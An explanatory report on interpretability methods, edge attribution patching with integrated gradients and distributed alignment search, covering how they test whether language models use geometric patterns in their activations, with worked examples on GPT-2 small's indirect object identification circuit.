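# Testing whether a model uses the geometry found in its activations: edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and distributed alignment search

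## Why finding a shape in activations does not show that the model uses it

Researchers have found that language models arrange related concepts in regular shapes in their activations. The months of the year lie on a circle, for instance, and the years of history along a curve. Finding such a shape does not show that the model uses it, and testing that requires a different kind of experiment. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and distributed alignment search (DAS) are two methods that can help test this. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs.

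### Activations and the parts that write them

A transformer, the standard type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many of the experiments in this field, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, so each vector is a point in 768-dimensional space.

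Each layer has two parts. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, move information between tokens. A head working at one position brings over a transformed, weighted mixture of what the earlier positions hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component reads the running total at its position and adds its own output to it, without overwriting the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An early component can influence a later one through the stream, but the later one need not read everything the stream contains.

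### What a probe or a plot can find

The simplest pattern in activation space is a direction. If activations for plural subjects consistently differ from those for singular subjects by roughly the same vector, that vector is a direction for grammatical number. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. In a circle of months, the points for the twelve months lie in order around a ring in a two-dimensional subspace. Representational geometry is the general name for such arrangements.

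Researchers find most of these shapes with two tools. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and plotting the activations along the first two or three often makes a shape visible. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled quantity, such as the month or the tense of a verb, from activations alone. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry that information. Neither tool measures what the later layers do with the activations.

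Suppose a small network takes a person's month of birth and age, and outputs a score that is zero or higher when the person is old enough to vote. Its hidden layer holds four numbers. The first two are the cosine and sine of the month's angle on a twelve-month circle, the third is the age, and the fourth is always 0. The output layer multiplies these by 0, 0, 1 and 10, adds the results and subtracts 18, so a 30-year-old born in June scores 12. If we average the activations for each month, with the same spread of ages in each, PCA will show a perfect circle. A probe can also identify the month every time. But the output layer multiplies both of the circle's coordinates by zero, so replacing June's coordinates with December's leaves the score at 12.

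Real models have many dimensions where a shape could appear without being used. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units' space therefore have no effect on anything downstream.

One reason a network can carry a shape it does not use is that the shape can come from the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle. The circle appears even in simple word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and have no later layers that could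 use the circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other kinds of symmetry.

The same difficulty applies to probes. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the coordinates of about 7,000 places from fixed word vectors and explained 50 to 59% of the variance. Predictions from the activations of Llama-2, a much larger transformer model, are considerably more accurate, but much of what looks like an internal map can be recovered from word associations before any layer has computed anything.

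The clearest demonstration comes from an older paper, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on the simplest of these networks still recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of that information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison on the ordinary training data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%.

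### Activation patching

To learn whether a model uses something in its activations, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on the output. Activation patching does this by running the model on one input while replacing a chosen activation with its value from another input. For example, researchers can run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one attention head. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that head's output with the stored one. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, the head carries something that matters for recalling where a landmark is.

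The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input differs from it in one respect and normally calls for a different output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing.

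A patch also detects only what differs between the two inputs. Both landmark prompts call for a place, so patching between them cannot reveal which parts of the model represent that requirement. The interpretation can also depend on the details of the procedure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) documents cases in which changing how the input was corrupted or how the output was measured led to a different interpretation.

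### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the work on both EAP-IG and DAS uses one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence that opens "When Mary and John went to the store" and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

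Researchers corrupt the sentence in several ways, depending on what they want to trace.

| Corrupted sentence | Right answer | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Sally** gave a bottle of milk to | None: Mary and John are about equally likely | Whether any name repeats |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a bottle of milk to | John | Which name repeats, and its position |
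| When **John and Mary** went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | Only the position of the repeated name |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, uses the version with a third name. Makelov and colleagues instead swap the order of the names. The answer is "Mary" in both of their sentences, but the model's internal signal amounts to "avoid the second name" in the clean sentence and "avoid the first name" in the swapped one. Patching only that signal from the swapped sentence into the clean one should therefore make the model avoid Mary and answer "John".

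In the accepted account of the circuit (the set of components and connections responsible for the behaviour), several heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before and record where. At the final token, "to", four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass that position on to the name mover heads in layers 9 to 11. This steers the name movers' attention away from John's place in the sentence, so they attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. The three main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. *ObserverBench* (2026) lists the published groups, in which the layer 11 heads are two backups and one head that makes the right answer less likely.

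Wang and colleagues had good evidence that the signal is mostly about position. When they patched the heads that first detect the repetition, using sentences with the position altered, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead changed the repeated name and kept its position, the logit difference fell less than 8% as much as it did from patching the S-inhibition heads.

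This account is incomplete. The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it is held at average values, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Knocking out all three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, so the single IOI circuit is something of an average. Still, few tasks offer a better test bed. The position signal has two values, so a single direction could carry it, and there is independent evidence of which heads write it and which read it.

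### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The model represents months as a circle" can mean any of four things:

1. The pattern is present in the activations.
2. Changing the pattern can change the output.
3. The model relies on the pattern on ordinary inputs.
4. The shape of the pattern matters, and not only the information it carries.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between information that is present, information that later computation uses, and the particular role a component plays.

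PCA and probes can show that information is present in a model's activations, but this implies little about whether the information influences the model's output. In the voting network, the month is present in the activations but has no influence on the output. Larger models show milder versions of this. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, a probe can often recover a word's category, but the directions it finds only weakly control the model's predictions.

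Changing a number in a model's activations can also change the output even if the model does not normally use that number. The fourth number in the voting network is always 0 for real people, so it adds nothing to their scores. But the output layer multiplies it by 10, so setting it to 3 raises a ten-year-old's score from −8 to 22. An experimenter who saw only that jump might wrongly conclude that the network uses this number to determine who can vote. In this report, a pattern counts as mechanistically grounded only when the model's own computation uses it on ordinary inputs, in the role that researchers claim for it.

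It is also hard to show that a model does not use a shape found in its activations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions it used did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the models. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. Yet further interventions suggested that some of this geometry affects which positions the models attend to. Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route, so unchanged performance after a deletion does not prove that the deleted information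 was unused.

Showing that a model uses the shape itself takes the most evidence. Suppose a network can work out which month comes five months after November. It might place the months on a circle and rotate by five-twelfths of a turn, so that its answer depends on the circular arrangement. Or it might store a separate response for each month, in which case the twelve points could lie anywhere as long as they stayed distinct. Swapping the activation for June with the one for December would change the answer in both networks. To tell the networks apart, an experiment has to disturb the arrangement while keeping the information, or move activations along the proposed curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with days and months.

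Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates how much each connection between components contributes to a behaviour. It helps test whether the model relies on whole attention heads and MLP layers when processing ordinary inputs, but not whether it relies on a pattern inside them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether changing a particular pattern can change the output. It learns a subspace and checks whether swapping its contents changes the output as a stated algorithm predicts. Neither method alone shows that the shape matters.

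## How edge attribution patching with integrated gradients finds a circuit

Activation patching can test any connection in a model, but each test takes a separate run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so testing all of them on 1,000 pairs of sentences would take over 32 million runs. The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, left out anything that took more than a week to run. That ruled out patching every connection in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, both small by current standards.

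Edge attribution patching (EAP) requires less computation because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several inputs.

### Nodes and edges

Both methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input embeddings, attention heads, MLP layers and output logits. Because the residual stream is a running total, each node's input is the sum of the earlier nodes' outputs. An edge from node u to node v represents u's contribution to v's input.

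There are so many edges because each node connects to every node in every later layer, and researchers count the edges into an attention head's queries, keys and values separately. A head uses its queries and keys to determine which positions it attends to, and its values to determine what information it takes from them. GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges into attention heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits.

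Patching an edge is more precise than patching a node. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. If we replace the output of an S-inhibition head with its corrupted value, every later component receives the corrupted output. If we patch only the edge from that head to one name mover, that name mover receives the corrupted output, and all the other components still receive the clean output directly. A drop in performance is evidence that this name mover uses the head's output.

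### The EAP score

Suppose we run the model on the clean input but corrupt the edge from u to v. Let zᵤ be the output of u on the clean input and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted input. Corrupting the edge shifts the input of v by z′ᵤ − zᵤ.

We also need to know how sensitive the model's performance is to that shift. Researchers usually turn the performance measure M into a loss, L = −M, so that a higher loss means worse performance. The gradient ∇ᵥL lists how fast the loss changes as each number in v's input changes. If the loss changed at a constant rate throughout the shift, the total change would be the size of the shift times the rate:

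EAP score of the edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

The dot means we multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the results. For example, if the shift is (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In the IOI task, where M is the logit difference, this means corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.7.

One run on the corrupted input gives z′ᵤ for every node, and one run on the clean input gives zᵤ. A single backward pass through the clean run gives the gradient at every node. Scoring each edge then takes only a dot product, so the number of passes through the model does not depend on the number of edges.

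*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this idea to edges, building on an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed. The paper tested whether EAP could recover circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. EAP did better on two of them than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a much slower method that patches edges and removes those that make little difference.

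EAP's scores are still first-order estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in these scores to curvature, which first-order estimates ignore.

### How EAP can miss an important edge

Saturation is a kind of curvature that causes particular trouble. Suppose the model's performance M depends on a single activation a, with M(a) = min(a, 1). Performance rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1 however large a becomes. Similarly, when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its attention scores makes almost no difference, though a large one would.

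Let a be 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers performance from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But EAP measures the slope only at the clean value, where the curve is flat, so it multiplies the shift of −2 by 0 and gives the activation a score of 0.

EAP-IG instead averages the slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4.

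| Method | Slope | Estimated change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Not used | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| EAP | 0, measured at a = 2 | −2 × 0 = 0 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 0.4 on average | −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 |
| EAP-IG with infinitely many steps | 0.5 on average | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |

The last row is the full integral of the slope along the path, which recovers the true effect exactly.

### The EAP-IG score

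Hanna and colleagues took this averaging from integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues had developed in 2017 to score the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. In a language model, they average along a straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted input, x′, and those of the clean input, x:

EAP-IG score of the edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

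Here m is the number of steps. The shift z′ᵤ − zᵤ is the same as in EAP, and only the gradient changes. With m = 1, the gradient is taken only at the clean input, so the formula reduces to EAP.

The model has to run on inputs that are part clean and part corrupted. It can process the average of the embeddings of "John" and "Sally", even though no sentence is halfway between the two names. In the IOI pair with a third name, only one token differs, so with m = 5 the second "John" becomes a vector that is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% "John", with "Sally" making up the rest. The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

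In a real network, unlike the example with one activation, blending the inputs changes activations throughout the model at once, and they may not move in straight lines. So even with infinitely many steps, EAP-IG would not give the exact effect of patching one edge while leaving the rest of the model clean.

### Why KL divergence works only with the averaged gradient

The logit difference can be used only when every input has a right and a wrong answer. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, can be used for any task. It compares the patched model's next-token predictions with the normal model's predictions on the clean input.

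EAP cannot use this divergence. As Syed and colleagues pointed out, EAP takes its gradient at the point where nothing has been patched, and there the two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence at that point is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would get a score of 0.

EAP-IG takes most of its gradients on blended inputs, where the predictions differ from those on the clean input and the gradient is generally not zero. With m = 5, four of the five points are blends, and the fifth is the clean input, which contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-KL.

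### Blending activations instead of inputs

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a similar method around the same time. They keep the input clean and move the activations in one layer from their corrupted to clean values, measuring the gradient along the way. Mueller and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-activations and the original EAP-IG-inputs.

Blending activations takes longer because changing an early layer also changes the layers after it, so each layer needs its own set of runs. With five steps, a 12-layer model needs about 60 runs instead of five. Hanna and colleagues compared the two versions on GPT-2 small and found that their circuits worked about equally well. They also tried a shortcut from another group's code that blends the activations of all layers in the same run. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI.

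A much simpler method averages just two gradients, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input. In the example above, the slopes at 2 and 0 are 0 and 1, so the estimate is exactly −1. EAP-IG beat this method on only one of six tasks, so most of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP seems to come from measuring the slope somewhere other than the clean input, not from following the path closely.

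Hanna and colleagues tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on three tasks, using between 2 and 50 steps. Two steps were too few for one task, but three or more gave similar results, and they chose five to be safe. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a pair of similar sentences may need fewer because their activations are closer together than those of, say, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

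*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) makes the estimate more accurate without extra computation by computing the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end. For a smooth function, doubling the number of steps then cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half.

### Choosing the edges

EAP-IG gives every edge a score, averaged over many pairs of inputs. The researcher then decides which edges to keep in the circuit.

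Syed and colleagues kept the n edges with the largest absolute scores. This can leave edges that lead nowhere. Suppose a small model has these four scores:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Head A → head B | 0.9 |
| Head C → logits | 0.3 |
| Input → head C | 0.2 |
| Head B → logits | 0.1 |

The top two edges are A → B and C → logits. B has no route to the output and C receives nothing from the input, so neither edge can carry information about the clean sentence to the answer.

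Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. With two edges, this picks C → logits and then input → C, which makes a complete path. Every node the search adds has a route to the output, though some may receive nothing from the input. The search may not find the best circuit of a given size, which they think is probably too hard to compute.

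Pruning then removes every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edge in the circuit, and repeats until no such nodes remain. In the example, this would delete the top two edges and leave an empty circuit, while the greedy choice would survive.

Selecting edges by absolute score keeps those that hurt the model's performance on the task as well as those that help. In IOI, for example, GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and these heads are part of how it arrives at its answer. Mueller and colleagues recommend absolute scores for explaining everything that affects the behaviour, and signed scores for finding a small set of edges that performs the task well.

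### Measuring faithfulness

The scores are estimates, so researchers must check separately that the chosen circuit accounts for the behaviour. They run the model on the clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted input. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source node computes during this run. If the circuit contains everything important, the model should behave almost as usual.

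Tasks use different scales, so Hanna and colleagues normalise the result:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In this formula, m is the circuit's performance, not the number of steps. The full model's performance is b on the clean input and b′ on the corrupted one. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that lower performance.

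On the IOI sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean inputs and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 therefore has a logit difference of about 2.3. Its odds in favour of the right name are about 10 to 1, compared with 45 to 1 for the full model.

This check patches all the excluded edges together, so it can expose problems that the scores miss by treating each edge separately. For example, if either of two edges can compensate for the loss of the other, both may get low scores, but leaving both out of the circuit would reduce its faithfulness.

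### How well it worked on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks. They looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with only 1–2% of its edges (roughly 325 to 650).

| Task | Example | Change in the corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | The sentence about Mary and John → Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" |
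| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → she | "Man" replaces "nurse" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or higher | The first year ends in 01 |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → Albania | A different capital |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | "Key" replaces "keys" |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → gems | An example of a different category |

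EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task when both methods used the task's own performance measure. The two were similarly faithful on IOI and gender bias. EAP-IG's faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 for small circuits on greater-than, and by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on capitals.

The largest gains came on subject–verb agreement and hypernymy. On agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected received no input from the rest of the circuit, so pruning removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the entire circuit. EAP also scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. The model needs that edge for this task, and EAP-IG scored it highly.

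On hypernymy, EAP-IG-KL found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit was only about half as faithful. But the EAP-IG-KL circuit was more than three times the target size, and it was also more faithful than the circuits built from exact patching. The paper warns that EAP-IG-KL may have done so well partly by leaving out heads that lower performance. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a circuit is complete.

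The results were most disappointing on IOI. With the logit difference as the loss, exact patching quickly found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, but EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. In the running example, the model might therefore still rely on a component that is missing from an EAP-IG circuit for IOI.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP also held in two larger models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). Exact patching would have taken too long on these models, so it was not run. Measuring the circuits' faithfulness, rather than scoring the edges, was the slowest part of the work.

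### Why better circuits do not require a better ranking

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching more accurately than EAP, which would be a reason to expect it to find better circuits. Its average error was usually slightly smaller than EAP's, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves.

On all six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, higher than EAP's. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges from most to least important, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from exact patching.

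These results are compatible because the two comparisons weight edges differently. A few edges with very large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. A comparison of rankings counts every pair of edges equally, including thousands of edges that barely affect the output and whose order makes no difference to the circuit. Among the 50 or so most important edges, EAP-IG agreed with exact patching more often than EAP did. So EAP-IG's scores are most useful for finding a small number of important edges, and small differences between lower-ranked edges mean little.

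### Why overlap with a known circuit is not enough

Before this work, researchers often judged a circuit-finding method by how many components its circuits shared with circuits worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this overlap can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail if it lacks an essential connection between them.

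They found a similar problem when comparing circuits for different tasks. For each pair of tasks, they measured overlap as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either, then tested how faithful each circuit was on the other task. Pairs with more overlap generally had higher faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.86, but much of that correlation came from pairs that shared very few or almost all of their nodes.

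The circuits for hypernymy and capitals had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. A single overlap score cannot capture this difference, which may arise because the hypernymy circuit was much larger and so more likely to contain the edges used for another task. Two versions of the greater-than task, one with prices and one with number sequences, had a similar overlap of 0.64, but each circuit worked well on the other task.

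If a researcher finds a circle in the output of a head, and EAP-IG selects the same head that an earlier paper identified, that agreement alone does not show that the selected circuit explains the behaviour. The researcher still needs to test the circuit's faithfulness separately.

### How researchers use EAP-IG now

EAP-IG has become a standard tool. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include thirteen discovery methods in *CircuitKIT*, their software library for finding and testing circuits, and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They have tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

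Researchers have applied EAP-IG beyond the original six tasks. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the circuits that make language models overstate their confidence in their answers. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to decide which parts of a model to change when editing its knowledge. *MINAR* (2026) adapts the method to graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items instead of text.

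In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the method to track how circuits change during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem and extracted a circuit at each checkpoint, using five integration steps to score each edge. They kept 5% of the edges because the problems were harder than the original tasks. Faithfulness was above 80% for most tasks, even before fine-tuning, when the model often gave the wrong answer, because faithfulness measures agreement with the full model whether or not that model is right. In the three tasks where they compared rates of change, the edges changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, which a method that scores only nodes would have missed.

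Many recent studies score only nodes, which is simpler and makes it practical to score individual neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for five models and six tasks. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring nodes, then kept the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits. When the nodes were whole heads and MLP layers, the circuits were similar across examples, but also across tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. Selection by EAP-IG may therefore show only that a component is important to the model in general, not that it does anything specific to the task.

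Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied more between examples. To score neurons for circuits at this level, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first used the version of integrated gradients that blends activations, with ten backward passes. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations when computing gradients and needs only one backward pass. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they used RelP to find almost perfectly faithful circuits of about 200 neurons.

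EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight-line path with one that adapts to the model, to avoid regions where the gradient is flat. But *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the two methods on IOI and greater-than, and EAP-IG found more faithful circuits on both.

The most persistent practical difficulty is that someone has to write a corrupted version of every clean input, and the choice of corruption affects which circuit the method finds. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score components without corrupted inputs by looking for what the gradients have in common across several paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, their method performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better. But they still used corrupted activations to test the circuits.

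## What edge scores can say about a direction or subspace

EAP-IG gives each edge a single score, but the edge carries a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). A claim about geometry usually concerns only one or two directions in that vector's space. Suppose a head's output contains a circle of months and also a signal for whether the sentence is a question, and a later MLP layer reads only the question signal. If the clean and corrupted sentences differ both in the month and in whether they are questions, the edge from the head to the MLP layer can get a high score from the question signal alone. A researcher who has plotted the circle might wrongly conclude that the MLP layer uses it.

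Scoring individual neurons helps only if the shape lines up with them, and a direction is often spread over many neurons. Splitting the edge score along the direction itself is more direct.

### Splitting an edge score

The EAP-IG score of an edge is the shift in u's output, z′ᵤ − zᵤ, multiplied by the averaged gradient at v's input, which we can call g. Let P be the projection onto the subspace in question, so that Pg is the part of the gradient inside the subspace. With I as the identity matrix, (I − P)g is the part outside it. The two parts add up to g, and the dot product is linear, so the score splits exactly:

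(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · g = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · Pg + (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (I − P)g

Projecting the shift instead of the gradient gives the same two numbers. For a single direction, the inside part is how far the activation moves along that direction multiplied by how fast the loss changes along it.

Suppose the shift is (3, 1) and the averaged gradient is (0.1, 2).

| Direction | Shift | Gradient | Contribution to the score |
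|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Both | | | 2.3 |

The first direction accounts for 90% of the squared length of the shift. If other pairs of inputs behave similarly, PCA will rank it first, and it will dominate any plot. But it contributes only 0.3, or 13%, of the total of 2.3.

In the IOI task, the subspace could be the direction that separates "avoid the first name" from "avoid the second name". We could split the score of each edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it. If the inside part is large, that would suggest that the name movers' attention depends on this direction.

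Many shapes appear in the residual stream but not in the output of any single head. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can project onto the subspace the edges from every node that has written to the stream by the layer where the shape appears. For each later node, we then add up the parts of its incoming edge scores that lie inside the subspace. The total estimates how much that node relies on the subspace.

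Researchers can also look for the components that write a direction, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does in a model that processes images and text. It explains the projection of a layer's activations onto one direction, rather than the model's performance, by computing gradients from that projection back to earlier heads. For directions related to spatial relations, a few heads had much higher scores than the rest. This method can show where a pattern comes from, but not whether later components use it.

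### What the split cannot show

Both parts of the score are gradient estimates, so they can be wrong for the same reasons as the score of the whole edge. We can check the inside part by patching it, which means running the model on the clean input, adding only P(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) to v's input, and measuring the change in performance. This takes one more run for each pair of inputs, which is practical once EAP-IG has narrowed the search to a few edges.

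The parts can also cancel. In the example above, the diagonal direction, which gives equal weight to both coordinates, scores 4.2, and the direction perpendicular to it scores −1.9. The total is still 2.3, but the diagonal seems to matter almost twice as much as the whole vector.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved a general version of this for patching. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect has the opposite sign. They also showed that, for one pair of inputs, the largest effect any single direction can have is half the sum of the whole vector's score and the product of the lengths of the shift and the gradient. In our example, the highest possible score is 4.3 and the lowest is −2.0.

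An edge with a score of zero can contain a direction with a positive score. If the shift is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), the whole vector scores 0, but the direction halfway between them scores 0.5 and the perpendicular direction scores −0.5. A researcher who searches for a high-scoring direction will therefore usually find one. Splitting the score between a subspace and its complement is more informative when the subspace was found without using the scores, such as from a PCA plot or a probe, and when the researcher reports both parts.

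The split also doesn't measure whether the shape matters. The inside part could be just as large if the months lay in a scrambled order in the plane of the circle.

### Making features the nodes of the graph

Researchers have more often dealt with the gap by changing what counts as a node. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used these features as nodes and introduced the version of integrated gradients that blends activations.

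An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. In Pythia-70M, the model they studied, the error held between 1% and 15% of the variance, depending on the activation. They kept the error as its own node. An activation is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its strength on that input, plus a constant and the error. If all these parts are scored with the same gradient, their scores add up to the score of the whole activation. The activation is split as before, but into thousands of parts that need not be perpendicular.

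On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison is biased in favour of features, because an error node can carry a lot of information that no feature describes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

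Marks and colleagues also tested whether the features they found had the expected effect on behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies with an equal mix of genders. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the classifier had been using the deleted directions.

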